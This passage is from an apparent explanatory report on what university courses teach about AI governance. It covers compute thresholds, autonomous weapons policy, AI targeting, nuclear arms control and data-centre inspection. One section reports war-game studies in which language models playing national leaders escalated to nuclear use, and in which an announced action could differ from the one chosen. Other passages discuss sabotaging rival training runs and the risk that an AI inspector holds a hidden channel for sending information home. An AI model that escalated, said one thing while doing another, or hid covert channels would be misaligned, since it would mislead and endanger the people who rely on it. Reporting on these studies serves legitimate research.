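Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a level of ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The 100 chips in a container could then train it in four years instead of 40. Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds are shortsighted. Heim defends them as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute mostly provide a delay. They hope that developers with the most compute will use it to build defenses, for example against cyberattacks, before dangerous abilities can be reached with little compute.

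A second objection is that the formula covers only the main training run. Developers also use compute to refine a model afterward and to let it work longer on each answer. They can also train a large model in private and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Lawmakers can respond by counting more of this compute, and the draft treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training. The compute used to produce answers is harder to regulate. Kimpson's monitor treats running a model as permitted work, so it would not flag a country that used a huge number of chips to run a dangerous one.

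Developers can also spread training over many sites. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though the model in our example is 40 times larger. Spreading chips out makes each site harder to see but does not reduce the number of chips needed, so a register of every chip, recorded at the factory, would still help, while satellites would help much less. Cloud companies would have to share information, because otherwise a customer could split a large run among several of them and stay below each one's reporting limit.

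The last objection is that China will make its own chips. Ansari cites experts who disagree about whether China is close to catching up or still years or decades behind. Domestic production is less of a problem for a treaty that China has joined than for export controls, because inspectors could visit Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. But it would weaken the United States' bargaining position. The United States can now offer access to better chips in return for inspections, and that offer will become less attractive as Chinese chips improve.

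## What do students learn about military uses of AI?

Armies use AI to find targets, to recommend which ones to attack and, in some weapons, to carry out the attack without human approval. Students can compare these uses by following the kill chain, the military's name for the steps of detecting a target, identifying it, deciding whether to attack and striking it. Software can do any of these steps, and most of the disagreement is about how much of the deciding it should do.

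### Autonomous weapons

MIT's undergraduates cover autonomous weapons in their session on drones. Besides Scharre's *Army of None* and the Pentagon's directive, the reading list on MIT OpenCourseWare includes a chapter on the law of war, an article on small drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and a piece by Lin-Greenberg about war games he ran as experiments. His players retaliated less when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. Drones might therefore make some crises less dangerous, but the drones in his games had remote pilots, so the result is weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

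A typical attack drone sends video over a radio link to a pilot, who steers it into the target. If the enemy jams the link, the drone usually crashes or drifts away unless its software can steer it the rest of the way. The software compares the camera image with images it has learned to recognize, locks onto a match and steers toward it. Whether this makes the drone an autonomous weapon depends on who chose the target. A pilot who picks out a tank and leaves only the last few hundred meters to the software has chosen the target, whereas the software chooses it when the drone flies to an area and attacks the first thing that looks like a tank.

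People in this field describe human control by saying whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. The table matches these phrases with the Pentagon's definitions, most of which DefenseScoop (2023) reproduced when the directive came out.

| Person's role | Pentagon's term | What the person does | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or group of targets | No |
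| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop the weapon | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Activates the weapon | Yes, unless it only does something like jamming equipment |

A missile that locks onto its target after launch is semi-autonomous, because someone has already chosen what it will hit. A supervised weapon counts as autonomous even though an operator can stop it. Other governments use vaguer terms. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Neither phrase sets how long an operator must look at a target before approving it.

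The war in Ukraine shows why armies want more autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Hitting one target with a small drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. Software that replaced some of them would let the same unit fly more drones and keep them working when jammed.

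It is less clear how far Ukraine and Russia have got with autonomous weapons. Ukrainian drones routinely use software to recognize targets and navigate. A CSIS report says that no one has fielded a fully autonomous system and describes Russia's V2U drone as the closest anyone has come, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The war provides much stronger evidence that armies want these weapons than that the weapons work.

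Peacetime testing can't settle that question either. Scharre (2019) notes in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that the self-driving car company Waymo had driven over 10 million miles on public roads to test its software. An army can't test its weapons this way, because it can't observe real combat until a war starts, and the enemy will then try to confuse them. Russia and Ukraine now have data from real combat. CSIS uses this to argue that the United States should start experimenting in its own exercises now, though exercises would not solve the problem Scharre describes.

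### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input from an operator. Operators must have a clear way to switch its functions on and off.

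An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive it. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles do not need this approval if they fire at objects such as incoming missiles and not at people. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones.

Students meet Michael Horowitz's theory of military innovation in the debate about an AI race. He also directed a Pentagon policy office when the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the original directive nor the revision explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders mistook the review for a barrier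 to building autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials declined to name any weapon that had gone through a review, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are.

A student who reads only the 2023 text will miss the later effort to revise it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. The deadline was September 3, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest published. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the defense secretary that a hurried rewrite could shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less room for judgment.

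Contracts can also limit autonomy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. Trump then told agencies in a June memorandum to make sure no vendor can block or disable AI that the military depends on.

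In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the military would keep records of how it selected targets. The House committee's version left more decisions to the Pentagon. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong limits in the final bill.

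### Targeting and decision support

Decision-support software leaves the attack to people but affects which targets they see. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video with satellite images, data from sound sensors, allied intelligence and reports civilians send through chatbots. Soldiers use it to see where everyone is, identify targets and keep their drones out of each other's way.

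The closest American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, became a formal Pentagon program in March 2026. In 2024, a U.S. Central Command official told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February, and that people checked its suggestions.

Reports from Gaza suggest that human review of targets chosen by AI can be very brief. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, though they knew the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that error rate held for the whole list, as many as 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants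 and called the program a database that analysts use to cross-check intelligence.

Scharre does not expect a person in the loop to catch every mistake, because people tend to trust machines too much. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries twice fired on friendly forces, and the crews in the loop failed to prevent it. In a psychology experiment, people followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building even after the experimenters told them it was broken.

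Directive 3000.09 would not require a senior review of a program like Lavender, because a person approves each strike. CSIS wants the Pentagon to count targeting software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would extend the definition to software that commands drones directly, but arguably not to a program that needs a person's approval, even if that person takes only 20 seconds. Tan also wants the definitions updated, but thinks the Pentagon can keep their basic structure (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

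### Does AI make human judgment more valuable?

MIT assigns Lindsay's article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* and chapters of Christian Brose's *The Kill Chain*, two readings that lead to very different expectations of military AI. Lindsay's article builds on *Prediction and Judgment*, which he published in 2022 with the economist Avi Goldfarb.

Goldfarb and Lindsay treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, where prediction means using the data you have to fill in what you don't know. When something becomes cheap, people use more of it, and whatever they use with it becomes more valuable. Cheap prediction therefore makes good data and human judgment more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay define judgment as deciding what matters and how much.

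Suppose an air defense crew sees an unidentified aircraft. Let *p* be the probability that it is hostile, *H* the harm if a hostile aircraft gets through, and *F* the harm of shooting down a friendly one. The crew should fire if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

Suppose an air defense crew must decide whether to fire at an aircraft that may be hostile. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a hostile one through, the crew should fire when the probability that the aircraft is hostile is above 50 percent. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times worse, the crew should wait until the probability is above 90 percent. AI can improve the estimate of that probability, but someone still has to decide how bad each mistake would be. That judgment may also change during a war, for instance if airliners start flying again.

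Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that the case for automation depends on the data and on how clear the judgment is.

| | Clear judgment | Difficult judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Automate | People decide with the help of AI predictions |
| Poor data | Automation is tempting but premature | People decide |

Supply and maintenance often belong in the top left of the table, while strategy usually belongs in the bottom right. An enemy can also move a task down the table by hiding, jamming the other side's AI or feeding it false data.

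In his own article, Lindsay argues that AI does so well in business because companies work within stable institutions. Laws, shared standards and routine transactions produce plentiful data and agreement about what counts as success. War destroys much of this, so he doubts that commercial results will carry over to combat. Armies that want to automate would first have to build organizations that can supply reliable data and decide what the machines are for.

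Brose is more worried about moving too slowly. He used to run the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and when the book came out in 2020 he was an executive at Anduril, a company that sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon. He argues that the United States has spent too much on small numbers of expensive ships and aircraft, which China has learned to find and destroy. He wants it to buy large numbers of cheaper autonomous machines and connect them, so that its forces can understand a situation, decide and act faster than the enemy. He still wants people in command, and thinks officers should delegate tasks to machines they have come to trust through testing, much as they delegate to subordinates.

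The war in Ukraine supports Brose's argument for cheap weapons in large numbers. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities and only 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. The Pentagon has adopted much of his program and plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement that includes "winning the cost exchange", which is essentially Jervis's question of how many dollars of defense it takes to offset a dollar of attack. But a faster kill chain helps much less once the enemy has one too. Russia and Ukraine both sped up their kill chains, and neither won a quick victory.

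The war in Ukraine also supports Lindsay's argument about institutions. The United States has more money and better AI companies than Ukraine, but CSIS finds that each American service is building its own network on top of Maven or beside it. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta connects every Ukrainian drone and sensor in a single network, something the American services do not have. Ukraine's soldiers and volunteers built Delta piece by piece to solve problems at the front, which suggests Lindsay may be too pessimistic about an army's ability to create the right conditions during a war.

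Gaza complicates Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that AI makes human judgment more valuable in war. If the reports are accurate, AI predictions produced far more potential targets than officers could consider carefully, so judgment did become scarce. But the army seems to have responded by giving each decision less thought. An army won't necessarily use more human judgment when that judgment becomes more valuable.

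Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote before AI agents could do much. In late 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and that require planning and many small choices as well as prediction. These tasks still fit the top left of Goldfarb and Lindsay's table fairly well, since a programmer can usually say what the software should do and test whether it works. An agent that has learned to predict a commander's choices from past decisions is harder to fit into their theory, because it could handle many of the routine judgments they reserve for people. It would be least reliable in a new kind of crisis, with few past decisions to learn from.

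### AI near nuclear command

None of the reading titles in MIT's sessions on AI and on drones concerns nuclear command, although mistakes there would do the most harm. In nuclear command, satellites and radars monitor for missile launches, officers judge whether a warning is real, political leaders decide how to respond, and crews carry out the order. A country can use AI to analyze warnings and still leave the launch decision to its leaders.

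In 1983, a Soviet satellite system detected sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds and reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was malfunctioning. Scharre worries that a future officer might trust a complex AI system more and be less able to see where its warning came from.

Arithmetic helps explain why Petrov's doubts were reasonable. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Suppose also that the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in a million. In a million days we would expect about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones, so an alarm has a 0.1 percent chance of being real. A system with a tenth as many false alarms would raise this to about 1 percent. But if leaders in a severe crisis put the chance of an attack that day at one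 in 1,000, an alarm from the original system would have about an even chance of being real. AI can't learn how likely an attack is from past surprise nuclear attacks, because there haven't been any.

Even with perfect software, leaders often won't know in advance what they will want to do. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders decided to attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. A machine with those orders would have attacked when the Soviets shot one down, but the leaders changed their minds.

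Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short political statement included no means of verification and left both countries free to use AI in early warning and planning. The Senate committee's draft law would similarly ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting.

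### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models, which are now well out of date, escalated at least some of the time, in ways that were hard to predict.

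Kenneth Payne, who wrote *I, Warbot*, published a newer experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

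These results would be alarming if a government planned to let such a model decide, but they don't show what would happen if it advised a president, who could ignore it or ask someone else. The models faced no real consequences and may have treated the game as fiction, in which crises tend to end dramatically. A game about rival nuclear powers with a long list of military options may also encourage any player to use those options.

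Researchers need people to play the same game as a language model to tell whether its choices come from the model or from the game. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on much of the general approach but chose different specific actions. The experts were playing a game, so their choices may differ from those of leaders whose own cities are at risk.

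### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Most governments say they want some kind of rules. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on October 29, 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states back a binding treaty.

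Before the convention's review conference in November, Peru's ambassador proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years, with a draft treaty by 2028. On November 21, governments gave experts two years to draft rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, a page for law students in Lausanne, Ziegler (2026) stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban.

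Countries have promised more in voluntary declarations. More than 50 have endorsed a 2023 American declaration that calls for testing, oversight by senior officials and the ability to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles for military AI, but the United States and China did not.

Supporters of a ban argue that the law of war requires decisions that a machine can't properly make, such as whether a soldier is trying to surrender or whether the military gain justifies the expected harm to civilians. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. Cheap weapons that need no operators could let a small group kill on a scale that used to take an army. Two sides' machines could also escalate a fight before anyone could step in. Scharre compares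 this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out nearly 10 percent of the U.S. stock market's value within minutes. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants binding rules against autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) calls on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

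Opponents of a ban reply that the law of war already applies to every weapon, and that an accurate machine might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. A broad ban could also outlaw defenses against missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond. The most serious objection is that a ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for human approval, and a government could change that with an update after the inspectors leave. A state that obeyed the ban could be at a disadvantage against one that cheated, particularly where jamming makes remote control unreliable.

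This is a strong argument against relying on a ban for military security, but a weaker one against having any rules. States accept many limits in war even though nobody can verify compliance in advance, and they investigate violations afterward. The Senate draft would make such investigations easier by requiring weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. A ban on only those autonomous weapons that target people would also restrict armies less than a general ban, because they could keep their missile defenses and many of the drones they use against vehicles. Russia and Ukraine would still have little reason to accept this narrower ban while they are fighting each other.

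## What lessons are drawn from nuclear weapons and their treaties?

Governments have spent 80 years trying to limit nuclear weapons, so people who want rules for AI often look to those efforts for models. The University of Georgia course *Arms Control and Disarmament* (Egel, 2024) covers nuclear treaties, then landmines, chemical weapons and biological weapons. No title on the reading list mentions AI. But in the final paper, worth a quarter of the grade, students must make two or three specific suggestions for arms control of an emerging technology, so a student who chooses AI has to work out which lessons apply to it.

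Other courses spend more time on threats than on treaties. In *International Security*, a graduate seminar at Georgia Tech, Hines (2024) assigns all of Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, a classic on coercion, and has the students divide up the reading. None of the required readings for the week on nuclear weapons is mainly about arms control.

### Arms control as a kind of strategy

Egel's students read the introduction and three chapters of Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). According to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), the book contains the most widely used definition of arms control. Schelling and Halperin consider arms control an extension of military strategy, because even enemies share an interest in making war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for.

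These aims can require more weapons. Suppose two countries keep their missiles in known places, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 80 percent of the other's. If each has 10 missiles, only two would survive, and a reckless leader might gamble on stopping those two. If each has 200, 40 would survive, enough to ruin the attacker. A treaty that cut both sides from 200 to 10 would save money but make a first strike more tempting.

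Missile submarines have a similar effect because they are hard to find. A country that has them doesn't need to launch at the first warning, and its rival has little to gain by striking first. Schelling and Halperin can therefore count buying submarines as arms control. Their goal is strategic stability, in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to rush its build-up.

In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argues that working with an enemy to prevent surprise attacks is compatible with a strong military policy. When each side has a force that can retaliate, he says, the situation resembles an exchange of hostages. Weapons that threaten cities but can't destroy the other side's missiles then have a strange advantage, because they deter an attack without tempting anyone to strike first.

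For AI, this definition covers more than limits on models or chips. Without any treaty, the United States could pay to protect its nuclear command networks from AI hackers, which would give it less reason to fear a disarming attack and give Russia and China less hope of carrying one out.

Governments also sign treaties for reasons other than stability. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three purposes: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Maurer finds that successful agreements have usually served more than one. His main example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defenses against missiles. Some supporters wanted fewer weapons of any kind, some wanted both countries to remain vulnerable so that neither would attack, and some wanted to hold back Soviet defenses. An AI treaty might need a similar coalition,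 including people who support it mainly because they think it would preserve an American lead.

### The Baruch Plan and the problem of who goes first

In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, released a plan for international control of nuclear energy. Advisers including David Lilienthal and Robert Oppenheimer had written it. They doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and to leave only safe activities to individual countries. Cheating would then be easy to recognize, because a country would break the rules just by having an enrichment plant, whatever its purpose.

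Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* says that in later talks, too, the Americans usually wanted inspection before disarmament and the Soviets wanted the reverse.

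Each government asked the other to take the risk during the transition. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had several. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without being able to check what the Soviets were building. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

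International ownership is hardest to arrange when one country is ahead, because the leader has the most to give up and the others have the most reason to catch up before agreeing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens proposals for a "CERN for AI", an international project modeled on the physics laboratory near Geneva, to the Baruch Plan. It notes that policymakers have shown less interest in such a project than in a national one. The United States and China would also have to agree on whether China opens its laboratories before or after American companies hand over their best models.

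### The test ban: limit what you can detect

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground, where tests were harder to detect. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive particles that other countries can collect thousands of miles away, but instruments at the time could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites and eventually reduced its request to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Negotiators left underground tests out rather than give up on a treaty.

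The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty benefited public health by reducing fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after 1963. Still, governments can learn to detect more over time. Zwetsloot assigns an article on how the test ban debate transformed seismology, and better instruments later made stricter limits possible. An AI treaty could likewise start with training runs in very large data centers, which satellites can find, while governments fund research on how to detect smaller ones. Developers would probably move their work to whatever the treaty still permitted, as the nuclear powers did.

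### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a bargain between haves and have-nots

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, treats countries unequally. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons for now because they tested them before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they can have civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

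The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which Egel assigns. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one bomb, or 8 kilograms for plutonium. Measurement alone can't always do this. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, 8 kilograms could go missing without exceeding the measurement error. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras.

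Accounting for declared nuclear material doesn't help much if a country is cheating somewhere else. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was an NPT member with inspected facilities and a secret weapons program. In 1997, the IAEA responded with a new type of agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but countries can decline to sign it. If inspectors find a violation, only governments can punish it.

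The NPT has still done better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. By 2007, 188 of the 192 UN members had joined the treaty, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race*. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

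Countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that the nuclear powers are not keeping their promise to disarm. A similar bargain over AI might give countries access to advanced chips if they accept inspections, and those countries would want to know what the United States and China were giving up.

### The missile treaties: counting and on-site inspection

In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Satellites could photograph the silos, so no inspectors had to visit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares this with similar talks in 1964, which failed because satellites were not yet good enough.

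The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify. It banned a whole class of land-based missiles, many on mobile launchers that could move at night to evade satellites. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realized they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either. The two sides settled for less access, including permanent monitoring of one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

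The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. In both treaties, negotiators asked for only the information needed to check compliance.

Little of this system is left. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, describes how the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe broke down, and how Russia stopped taking part in New START's transparency measures in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia can deploy, expired on February 5, 2026. The two countries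 still belong to the 1963 test ban and the NPT, and have a crisis hotline, but none of these caps their arsenals.

Arms control agreements are possible in tense periods, not only when relations are good, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. The 1963 test ban, for example, came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

### How much can an inspector see?

Coe and Vaynman, whose article Egel assigns, start from the same puzzle as Fearon's theory of war. Militaries cost about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016, so rivals should be able to find a deal that gives both the same security for less money. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for why they don't, fear of cheating, incomplete because a government that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go everywhere.

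One lesson is that inspectors learn too much. A visit that shows whether a base contains banned weapons also shows how to attack the base. A deal must therefore be transparent enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but secure enough that the inspecting state won't use what it learns to attack or gain a military lead.

Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, we can write the transparency requirement as

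[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects the effort itself, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses if it is caught or if the new weapon becomes known. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

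Suppose λ is 0.2, *G* is 35, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 35 − 1 = 6. If satellites and spies detect only 20 percent of attempts, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.16) × 10 = 3.6, so the state will cheat. Detection has to reach 50 percent before the loss is also 6. Inspectors can raise detection to that level, but the more they see, the more useful their knowledge is in a war. If the inspected state remains safe up to a detection rate of 70 percent, a deal is possible at any rate between 50 and 70 percent, but if it is in danger at 40 percent, no deal is possible.

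In the model, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violation leaves both sides where they would have been without a deal, so they lose nothing by making one.

The two requirements conflicted in Iraq. In the 1990s the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, and was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The same Iraqi office hid the weapons programs and protected Saddam. Inspectors could not investigate it without learning about his security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had suspended its programs, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

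Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces, partly because inspections would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40 percent of all arming in two centuries. That makes the cases important, but causes other than the trade-off may also have contributed to that arming. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from domestic political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

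### Inspecting a data center

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and American inspectors visit a Chinese data center that trains commercial models and also runs targeting software for the army. The table shows what the inspectors might learn from different levels of access.

| What inspectors can check | What it shows about compliance | What else it reveals |
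|---|---|---|
| The site's power use | How busy the site is, but not what it is doing | Very little |
| The number of chips and what they compute | Whether a large training run is likely | How much compute China has |
| Code, training data and copies of models | Fairly precisely what the site has trained | Trade secrets, military uses and weaknesses that hackers could exploit |

The first level is too little and the third is probably too much. China could move the army's software elsewhere, but the inspectors would then want to know what else was happening at the new site. A better solution, similar to the INF sensor, would be a device that adds up the operations in each training run and reports only whether the total is within the limit. The countries would have to trust the device, and engineers have not finished building one.

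Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could also do the inspecting, examining the code at a site and reporting only whether it complies. Unlike a human inspector, it could be erased afterward. But China would worry that an American-built inspector had a hidden way to send information home, and an international agency would face the same suspicion after what happened in Iraq.

A further difficulty is that AI has many civilian uses. Two of Egel's last readings apply the trade-off to newer technology, and one of them, *Dual Use Deception* by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, studies how dual use limits arms control. Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more to tell similar uses apart, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology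 is widespread. AI has both problems, though a limit on the largest training runs would avoid some of this difficulty because it would apply to relatively few sites.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If a treaty is out of reach, threats might restrain governments instead. During the Cold War, neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return, a situation that strategists named mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, think something similar already applies to AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The argument has five steps:

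1. A country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other country. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals would regard both outcomes as threats to their survival, so they would rather stop the project than wait.
3. They would find out in time, because large data centers are visible and AI companies are easy to spy on.
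4. They could stop the project. Insiders or hackers could quietly spoil a training run, and if that failed, rivals could openly attack the cooling or power systems, or fire missiles at the data center.
5. Each government knows all this, so none makes a bid for dominance.

The second step is plausible, but history only partly supports it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. For the fourth step, they cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. The worm delayed Iran's enrichment program but did not end it.

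The fourth step also has to be more reliable than its nuclear counterpart, because sabotage is a far milder punishment than nuclear destruction. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and a failed project at −20. Even if rivals can stop the project 80 percent of the time, the expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4, so the government goes ahead. Rivals need a success rate above 83 percent to deter it. Under MAD, if nuclear destruction were a loss of 10,000, a 1 percent chance of it would be enough. Rivals could add threats against other targets, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but they would then also risk a wider war.

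Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to maintain this arrangement by agreeing on what level of escalation each action represents, building data centers far from cities, preparing better cyberattacks, and accepting inspections so that nobody sabotages ordinary AI services by mistake.

### Would sabotage keep the peace?

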